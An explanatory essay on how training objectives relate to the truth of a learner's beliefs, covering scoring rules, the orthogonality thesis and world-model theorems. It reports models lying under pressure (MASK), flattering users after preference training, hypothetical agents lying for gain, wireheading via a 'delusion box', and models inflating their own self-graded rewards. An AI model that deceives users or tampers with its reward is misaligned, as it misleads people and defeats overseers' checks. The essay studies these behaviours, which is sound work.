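# Training objectives and the truth of what a learner believes

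## What it means for a learner to believe something true

A learner is a system shaped by trial and correction, such as a neural network whose parameters are adjusted during training or a species whose instincts evolved by natural selection. Its objective is the quantity that this process increases or decreases, such as a loss, a reward or evolutionary fitness. The objective often contains no term for truth, yet language models answer many factual questions correctly, and animals usually know where to find water.

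People disagree about how far we can rely on training to give a learner true beliefs. Some argue that success at many goals requires an accurate picture of the world. Others argue that learning from payoffs favours useful beliefs, which may be false. Others propose training on accuracy alone. The orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is relevant to all three positions. They are hard to compare until we define "belief", "honest" and "independent of truth".

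### How an objective changes a learner

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes its training in two phases. In the first, a program feeds the model the start of a passage, looks up which token follows, and shifts the model's parameters slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The program checks only which token came next, not where New Orleans is. A model with only this training is called a base model.

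Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining, and it uses examples, human preferences or rewards. In the best-known method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated higher. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

Developers can also reward correctness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI weather reporter that reads a station's measurements. It gets a reward of 1 for each answer that states a measurement correctly, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on truth, but only about things the developers can check. If the station has no instrument for sunshine, the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

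Natural selection changes the inherited dispositions of a population, not of any individual, as variants that leave more descendants become more common. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that humans are partly products of such a process and still track the truth as a by-product, "at least in some domains some of the time". Much of the dispute is about how wide those domains are.

### Belief, report and world

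*The Useful Idea of Truth* retells a story that developmental psychologists use to test whether a child can tell belief from reality. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally will look, children under about four say "the box". Older children say "the basket", because they keep track of Sally's belief separately from the marble's location. Her belief has a truth-condition, a way the world could be that would make it true. Sally's belief determines where she looks, but what she finds there depends on where the marble is.

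A learner's beliefs are what its internal state treats as true, as shown by its predictions and choices, whether or not it reports them. A report is the learner's answer to a question. It is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the learner believes most probable. Friedl and colleagues define both notions formally with causal diagrams and illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong and he repeats it, his call is honest but false. In a variation of this example, a referee wrongly suspects that his linesmen took bribes, so he disbelieves their correct report that a player was onside. He announces "onside" anyway because he is afraid of the crowd, which makes his call truthful but dishonest.

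Accuracy here means how close a belief is to the truth. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* distinguishes it from honesty by imagining a chatbot in 1543 that has to say whether Copernicus is right. One version thinks he probably is, but notices that the user is a clergyman and answers that heliocentrism is false. Its belief is accurate, but its answer is dishonest. Another version thinks heliocentrism is false because the Pope rejects it, and says so. This answer is honest, even though the belief behind it is inaccurate.

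What a real model believes can also be separated from what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 test items, each pairing a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood with neutral questions about the same fact. It treats consistent neutral answers as the model's belief and counts a lie whenever the answer under pressure contradicts that belief. Among the ten ranked models, the share of lies ranged from 27% to 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The negative correlation may not hold for models later than early 2025, but it does show that a test of factual knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

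Some truths would become false if one believed them. "There are cats and I do not believe that there are cats" could be true of somebody, but it would be false of anyone who believed both halves. *Should You Believe the Truth?* uses such cases against the norm that one ought to believe all and only truths, and argues that many ordinary claims are partly about one's own beliefs. This problem does not arise for questions about rainfall or arithmetic.

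### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Beliefs come in degrees. A learner is calibrated if the claims it holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that calibration guarantees little. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days, and we compare three forecasters by their Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none).

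| Forecast on odd / even days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate, 50%, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to pack an umbrella. The one who alternates between 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but always distinguishes wet days from dry ones, and gets a much better score. The Brier score is the sum of the other two columns. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Refinement is how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast, so lower is better. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the same split holds for every proper scoring rule, a class that includes the Brier score.

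Calibration does not require knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can guarantee it in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Calibration also does not imply honesty. A forecaster who has spotted the odd-even pattern but still announces 50% every day gives calibrated reports while hiding what she believes.

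A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than state her real probability. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. According to the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and he proposed the quadratic one in 1950. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 and reports some number r. Her expected penalty is

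0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term vanishes at r = 0.7, which leaves an expected penalty of 0.21. If she claims certainty (r = 1), she expects a penalty of 0.30. The squaring is essential because with plain distance as the penalty, she would expect 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which keeps falling until r reaches 1. She would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating her real probability and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

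*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that scoring an answer as simply right or wrong is proper but not strictly proper, because the score depends only on whether the forecast is above or below one half. A learner rewarded this way has reason to give its best guess, but not to distinguish 51% confidence from 99%.

The usual loss for text prediction is the logarithmic score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training a base model therefore favours correct probabilities, though they are probabilities about text.

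For people, a scoring rule can set a payment. Someone who states a probability x for an event could be paid 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot collect the money and might not care about it. In training, the score instead determines how the model's parameters change, whatever the model cares about. Friedl and colleagues add that the resulting honesty has to persist in later use, when the model gets no reward for its answers.

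### Three ways to be independent of truth

The statement that an objective "has nothing to do with truth" can mean at least three things, and it is true or false only relative to a particular set of questions.

- An objective is independent of truth *in its formula* if no term in it refers to whether an answer is true.
- It is independent *in its best solution* if the behaviour that scores best would be the same however the world had turned out.
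- It is independent *in its value* if the score is statistically unrelated to whether the answer is true.

Which text predictor is best depends on what is true, even though the formula for the training objective contains only tokens and probabilities. If New Orleans had been in Texas, people would have written "Texas", and a different predictor would be best. Where most writers are right, a model that favours the true continuation also tends to get a lower loss.

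If a coin toss replaces the objective, the learner receives 1 for heads and 0 for tails after every answer. The formula has no term for truth, every way of answering has an expected reward of one half whatever the facts are, and the toss carries no information about the answer. A reward for answering "yes" is an intermediate case. Its best solution is to answer "yes" whatever the facts are, but the reward still correlates with truth if "yes" is the true answer to most of the questions.

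| Objective | Formula | Best solution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | depends on truth | depends on truth | depends on truth |
| Text prediction | independent | depends on truth | depends on truth |
| Reward for "yes", where "yes" is mostly true | independent | independent | depends on truth |
| Coin toss | independent | independent | independent |

Natural selection is in the same category as text prediction, at least for facts that bear on survival. Fitness is measured by the number of descendants, but which behaviour leaves the most descendants depends on facts such as where the predators are.

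Text prediction is linked to truth only through what people write. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so on that question text prediction is independent of truth in all three ways. The link can also fail when the training text contains the correct answer. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would assign the correct solution 50% of the combined probability of the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters assigned it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, and when that rule outnumbered the correct solutions four to one, the model assigned the higher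 probability to the false solution in 90% of pairs.

The contrast between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which is still far below commercial size. One false rule, constructed differently, lost out to the correct solutions, for reasons that remain unclear. Overall, though, these models filtered out some unpredictable error but not consistent error, as one would expect if the objective favours whatever is predictable.

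### Whether language models have beliefs

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs for its reports to match. Murray Shanahan, a prominent sceptic, argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means: a system that only has to predict text may still track the truth in order to predict well, much as evolved animals do. The reply establishes a possibility and no more, so they propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief:

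- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and survives rephrasing. A model that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject the negation.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output, so that altering it changes what the model writes.

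Researchers usually look for a model's beliefs with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity. A probe can meet one standard for belief but fail another. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that identified true sentences with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Those probes had evidently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

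Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, but the newest evidence is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 differently worded requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number inferred from some of its responses should predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance gives 50%. For weak models, it was only loosely related to the other responses. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of that predictive power, so asking is a reasonable way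 to measure belief, at least when nothing pushes the model to lie.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that they amount to belief. They also found that a belief need not be a fixed property of the model. When two models reasoned several times about the same case, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow.

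## What the orthogonality thesis implies for beliefs and for honesty

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

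Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, stresses that this notion leaves out wisdom and good values. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can predict Tuesday's pains as well as anyone.

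Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes skill at prediction and planning, so an agent that predicts badly is less intelligent. Changing an agent's goal while holding its intelligence fixed leaves its overall skill at both unchanged. The orthogonality thesis makes goals independent of intelligence, but it does not make beliefs independent of truth.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication or defect, so any extra difficulty in building it comes only from how hard the goal is to pursue. The argument for the strong form starts with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We could easily work out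 which plans would yield the most paperclips, because that is a factual question. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid would face the same question, and nothing about its goal would stop it from finding the answer. The argument thus assumes that both we and the agent can form accurate beliefs.

### Why accurate beliefs serve most goals

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence: some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents will tend to seek them whatever they ultimately want. Many kinds of information belong on his list. Decision theory gives the reason in a short formula. Let U(a, w) be how well action a serves the goal if the world is in state w. An uninformed agent has to choose one action for all the states it considers possible, while an informed agent can choose the best action for each. The value of the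 information is the difference,

E[max U(a, w)] − max E[U(a, w)],

where E is the average over states and each maximum is over actions. The difference is never negative, because the informed agent can always do what it would have done anyway.

Suppose a paperclip agent can send one truck to one of two warehouses. One holds enough wire for 1,000 paperclips, and the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is the northern one. If it sends the truck north, it expects 600 paperclips. If it could find out where the wire is first, it would expect 1,000, so the information is worth 400 paperclips. An agent that wanted to destroy the wire, or to sell it and give the money to a hospital, would have the same kind of reason to find out.

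There are thus two reasons to expect more capable agents to have more accurate beliefs. The first is that Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes prediction, but this only means that we would not call a bad predictor highly intelligent. The second, more substantial reason is that information is useful. Later theorems about world models develop this idea into a claim about what any sufficiently successful agent must contain.

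### Why honesty depends on the goal

An agent that reasons about consequences chooses what to report as it chooses any other action. Suppose the paperclip agent has learned that the wire is in the north. If a rival asks where the wire is, a true answer may leave the agent with 1,000 fewer paperclips, so it has reason to lie. If its own driver asks, it has reason to tell the truth. Its belief is the same in both conversations. An agent with a final goal of never lying would not deceive even the rival, and would accept the loss.

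Capability can still give an agent reasons to be honest. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good bargains if partners cannot trust it, and that it might even adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal to become trustworthy. But this reason is weakest where partners could not detect a lie, which is also where people most need the agent to be honest.

An agent's beliefs can also be calibrated when its reports are not. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 bridges a 70% chance of bearing a heavy lorry, and 70 of them do. Its beliefs are calibrated, but if it earns a fee for every bridge that a client decides to use, it may announce 95% for all of them. Getting better at predicting which bridges will hold would improve its beliefs without giving it any reason to report them. Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated negatively with honesty and positively with accuracy,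 as one might expect if models can become more accurate without becoming more honest. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can make the two improve together.

### Why the thesis does not make accuracy independent of the objective

The orthogonality thesis does not entail the similar-sounding claim that *the accuracy of a learner's beliefs is independent of the objective that shaped the learner*. If that claim were true, training on almost any objective could leave a successful learner with almost any level of accuracy. One reason the thesis does not entail this is that it varies the goal while holding predictive skill roughly fixed, whereas the other claim lets accuracy vary.

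The two claims also differ in that one concerns the objective of a learning process, while the other concerns the final goals of the agent it produces. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* uses animals as an example. Selection favours animals that spread their genes, but no animal has that as its internal goal. Animals pursue rough stand-ins, such as food. A thesis about which goals an agent could have does not determine which beliefs a given objective would produce.

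Most of the arguments for the orthogonality thesis do not carry over to beliefs. Under the heading "proving too much", Arbital discusses whether arguments that a brilliant mind could want nothing but paperclips would also show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Argument | Applied to unusual goals | Applied to false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The space of possible minds is vast | Some minds in it want only paperclips | Some minds in it believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but they may be weak or defective |
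| The same means serve many ends | A paperclip agent can do science as well as a kind one | No parallel, as wrong sums lead to bad plans |
| Agents protect their goals | A new goal would mean fewer paperclips, so the agent keeps the old one | An agent unsure of the sky's colour has reason to look and revise its belief |
| Some designs accept any goal | The formula has an open place for the goal | No known design works well whatever it takes 2 + 2 to be |

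The argument from the size of the space of possible minds still holds, but it is the least informative of the arguments because it applies to almost any property a mind could have.

The thesis also doesn't support the opposite claim, that every objective leads to accurate beliefs. A learner rewarded for answering "yes" can get a perfect score without knowing anything. The thesis is about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible, and leaves open which objectives produce intelligence. Dung lists this among the unsolved questions in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, noting that training can make a system excel at maximising almost any reward that is not too rare, but that a wide range of difficult real-world skills may require particular kinds of reward.

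### When false beliefs or ignorance serve the goal

*Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group text on Bostrom's later book, questions whether better means-end reasoning must bring truer beliefs. Bostrom's paper already contains several exceptions. In the simplest, learning where the wire is would use up material for 500 paperclips, but the information is worth only 400, so the agent should stay ignorant. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may need little knowledge of its own. Even inconsistent probabilities can be harmless. A bookmaker could exploit them with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but an agent that never bets is at little risk. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

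Some goals require little knowledge. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which can avoid heat and cold without any idea of what a job is. Other goals can make use of much more. Bostrom points out that more computers would yield more digits of pi, so an agent that wants to calculate those digits and is able to build computers has a use for physics and engineering as well as arithmetic. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them to become surer that it had succeeded. How much an agent needs to know depends on its opportunities as well as its goal. Information that could never change any of its decisions is worth nothing to it as a means.

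The formula also assumes that nobody else can see what the agent believes. If trading partners could see its beliefs, a false belief might get it a better deal than a true one. A belief that others can see works partly like a report, so the goal directly influences it.

The clearest exceptions are goals about the agent's own mind. Bostrom mentions final goals that involve not knowing certain facts. An agent's goal could also be to believe that it has made a million paperclips. It might achieve this by making them, but if it can edit its own memory, a false belief is far easier to produce. Greater intelligence would make this agent better at deceiving itself.

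A related case has a formal treatment. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave theoretical agents a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out the argument for an agent that seeks reward. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r, which is below 1, be the average reward it can earn without the box. With the box it would always observe the maximum reward of 1, so trying to use it is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p), which generously allows for full reward if there is no box. Using the box is better as soon as

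p > 1/(2 − r).

If ordinary work earns 0.5, the agent should use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and exploration can raise p as close to 1 as necessary.

This agent needs accurate beliefs to find the box and operate it. It may know what it has done, but afterwards it learns little about the rest of the world from its observations. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish the reward that a supervisor gives from the reward that the agent observes, and use a "self-delusion function" to map the first to the second. The two rewards are equal when nobody has tampered with anything. If the agent has set its sensor to show 1 permanently, the observed reward no longer depends on the reward the supervisor gives.

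Ring and Orseau argue that even an agent whose goal is to predict well would choose the box, because observations it generates itself are easier to predict than the world. Such an agent can have very accurate beliefs about a world that it has made trivially simple. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an agent seeking knowledge may prefer the real environment if it cannot yet predict that environment and the box cannot produce truly random observations.

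*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a version of this on two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model graded its own answers, and in one condition this grade was its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. The effect varied by task. Mistral-7B, the other model, inflated its grades on simple arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75. These results show that rewarding high self-assessment can leave a model with little incentive to be accurate about the task or about itself. They do not show that either model came to believe its answers were good, because the grades are reports.

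How much these exceptions matter depends on how common such goals will be. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems. One possible reason is that training can only properly supervise goals about an agent's own sense data. If so, agents with a motive to tamper with their own inputs would be common.

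### Whether beliefs and values are separate

The discussion so far treats beliefs and goals as separate parts of an agent. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that real agents do not divide into a belief part that improves with intelligence and a value part that stays the same. She also rejects the opposite view, that all highly intelligent agents end up with the same goals. She agrees with the reading given here that orthogonality would be hard to defend for beliefs. But she thinks this counts against orthogonality for values too, because a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, so that it still acts the same way.

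Two agents with different beliefs can always choose alike if their values differ in a way that compensates. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 0.5. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to it if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, while leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 and 8. It expects 5 from taking the umbrella and 4 from leaving it, so it takes it. A second agent gives rain a probability of two-thirds but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. It expects 10/3 and 8/3, which is the same ratio, so it takes the umbrella too. A bet on rain would not distinguish them either, because the second agent also cares half as much about money it wins when it rains. If it rains on half of such days, only the first agent is calibrated.

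This makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, since a false belief and an odd preference can produce the same behaviour. The problem matters less as evidence accumulates. When the first agent has seen enough to be 99% sure of rain, the second is 99.5% sure, so their beliefs hardly differ. Taylor's trade allows the largest differences in belief on questions that evidence leaves open.

Her argument from concepts goes further. An agent has to state its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and learning can change that. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level, but perhaps an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. The same could happen to the concepts a goal of honesty relies on, such as "belief" and "assertion". If learning distorts them, an agent that started out honest might end up following a distorted version of that goal.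 A commenter replied that the weak form of the thesis survives, because some path of learning could still lead an agent to any coherent goal that fits its more realistic picture of the world. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone trying to keep one particular goal in place.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that knowledge and values are not separate, because they evolved together in living things and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This dependence affects which subjects an organism knows about more than whether its beliefs about them are true. Goals direct an organism's attention, as we would expect if information is valuable only when it can change a decision.

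### Whether accurate beliefs would correct the goal

Another objection would undo the split between belief and honesty. If there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent should discover them along with other truths, and if it is rational, it should act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends this argument by analogy. We can imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it denies, but we would not expect a superintelligence to be like that. Nor, on this argument, should we expect one to miss the fact that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, add that humans can reflect on and revise their goals, so an agent with general intelligence should be able to as well.

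Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could revise its goal but would have no motive to, because a new goal would lead to fewer paperclips. The moral realist can answer with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung points out that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine calls killing wrong and then kills without hesitation, internalists will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion does nothing to stop the machine.

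The analogy with evolution also fails, because someone who denies evolution will make wrong predictions, for instance about bacteria and antibiotics, while an agent can want paperclips without getting any prediction wrong, including predictions of what people will say about morality. Even if the realist argument succeeded, it would not guarantee honesty, because an agent persuaded that pleasure is the only good would still lie whenever a lie produced more pleasure.

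### From what is possible to what is likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people cite Bostrom's arguments as if they showed that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, when they show at most that such combinations are possible. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the thesis is ambiguous. Bostrom himself notes that a combination may be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more careful version, which is that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

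The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly capable liar is possible, but not how often training would produce one. Developers mostly want systems that people can live with, and they may succeed. Dung offers some evidence that they may not, from game-playing systems that have become very good at collecting badly chosen rewards, for instance by moving in circles forever. These systems show that skill can serve a pointless reward in a narrow setting, but they are far from generally intelligent, so the evidence is only suggestive.

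*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that, in a competitive world, agents whose goals lead them to expand their intelligence and their models of the world would outcompete agents devoted to paperclips. A commenter objected that ants do very well without much intelligence. If the essay is right, selection would favour more knowledgeable agents, but not necessarily honest ones, since the essay grants that an agent can understand human morality perfectly without adopting it.

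## The view that success at many goals requires accurate beliefs

Information helps an agent with most goals, but an agent might do well without much of it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between sensing and acting, because an agent can use the world itself as its best model. If he is right, training could produce a very capable agent with hardly any beliefs.

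Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment behaves. They also give a bound on the reconstruction's error.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can choose from at least two actions. If it takes action a in state s, there is a fixed probability P that the next state will be s′. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of approximate values for all these probabilities.

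A goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and they can offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. Truth is not part of this goal, since the robot succeeds if it does either, whatever it believes.

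The performance condition has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would achieve the maintenance goal half the time, a robot with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The condition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

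Given such an agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from its choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with probability 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound on the error is 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs depth 2,001 for the same bound of 0.05, so even an agent that does badly at very long goals must have an accurate model. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

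The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

### How to read a probability off an agent's choices

Suppose a push opens a certain gate with probability 0.7. We give a robot the goal of either pressing a green button and then having the gate open at most k times in ten pushes, or pressing a red button and then having it open more than k times. The robot has to choose a button before the first push and cannot influence how often the gate opens, so its best choice depends only on k and the probability of 0.7.

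| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

We ask the robot the question for each k in turn and note where it switches from red to green. A perfect robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. (For small failure rates, Richens and colleagues subtract a half from k before dividing by ten, which gives 0.65.) A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten pushes reveal its estimate only roughly. More pushes would narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Ten pushes already need a depth of 21, with one step for the button and two for each push.

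An imperfect robot with δ = 0.2 may press the worse button only if that button is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse button is 54% as likely to succeed at k = 6 and 62% at k = 7, so the robot still has to switch at 7. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, then planned from what they had learned. With goals of depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, the error for the least experienced agents fell only to 0.155, because testing an agent on harder goals cannot recover knowledge it doesn't have.

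All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The extraction still worked because they did well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version that requires only good average performance and also covers agents that choose partly at random. The experiment is weaker evidence on Brooks's question because these agents had explicit models and planned with them. It confirms that the procedure can find a model, but it does not show that agents built without one acquire it.

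### Agents that cope with a changed environment

An earlier theorem concerns agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, illustrate it with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that lowers fever. On the old ward, patients without a fever were probably not infected, but on the new one the absence of fever means little. To judge this correctly without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, not just which things tend to occur together.

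In the formal version, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The environment can change through interventions, which set or transform a variable regardless of the others, or through random mixtures of interventions. The agent knows how the environment has changed. If it decides optimally under all these changes, its decisions determine the complete causal network behind the payoff in all but a few finely tuned environments. If it falls slightly short, the network can still be recovered with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, though weak causal links may be missing. The proof again uses switching points, which are found by varying the mixture of interventions until the best decision changes.

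The converse also holds, because an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change. But the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is reasonable for diagnosis but not for steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect that this second assumption could be dropped, and that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge.

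Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could achieve every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, as long as it can predict how both will change.

Even a perfect agent cannot answer some causal questions. Nayebi proves that knowing the probable results of every action is not enough to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure exactly those who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. The recovery rates are the same in both cases, so a doctor could prescribe as well as possible and still believe the wrong explanation.

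### Accuracy only where goals test it

The performance condition requires decent results on every goal up to a given depth, but real agents do better on some goals than on others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and current state eventually fails this condition. Whatever failure rate below 1 is allowed, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal. Small flaws can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one leg of a journey does less than half as well as possible on 70 such legs in a row.

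They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone, as with the gate. The agent chooses between getting exactly r successes in n tries and getting exactly r + 1. If its failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For a perfect agent and ten tries, this is about 0.045, compared with 0.14 under the 2025 bound. For an imperfect agent, the comparison depends on the length of the goals. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the 2025 bound becomes better if the agent can sustain its performance at great depth.

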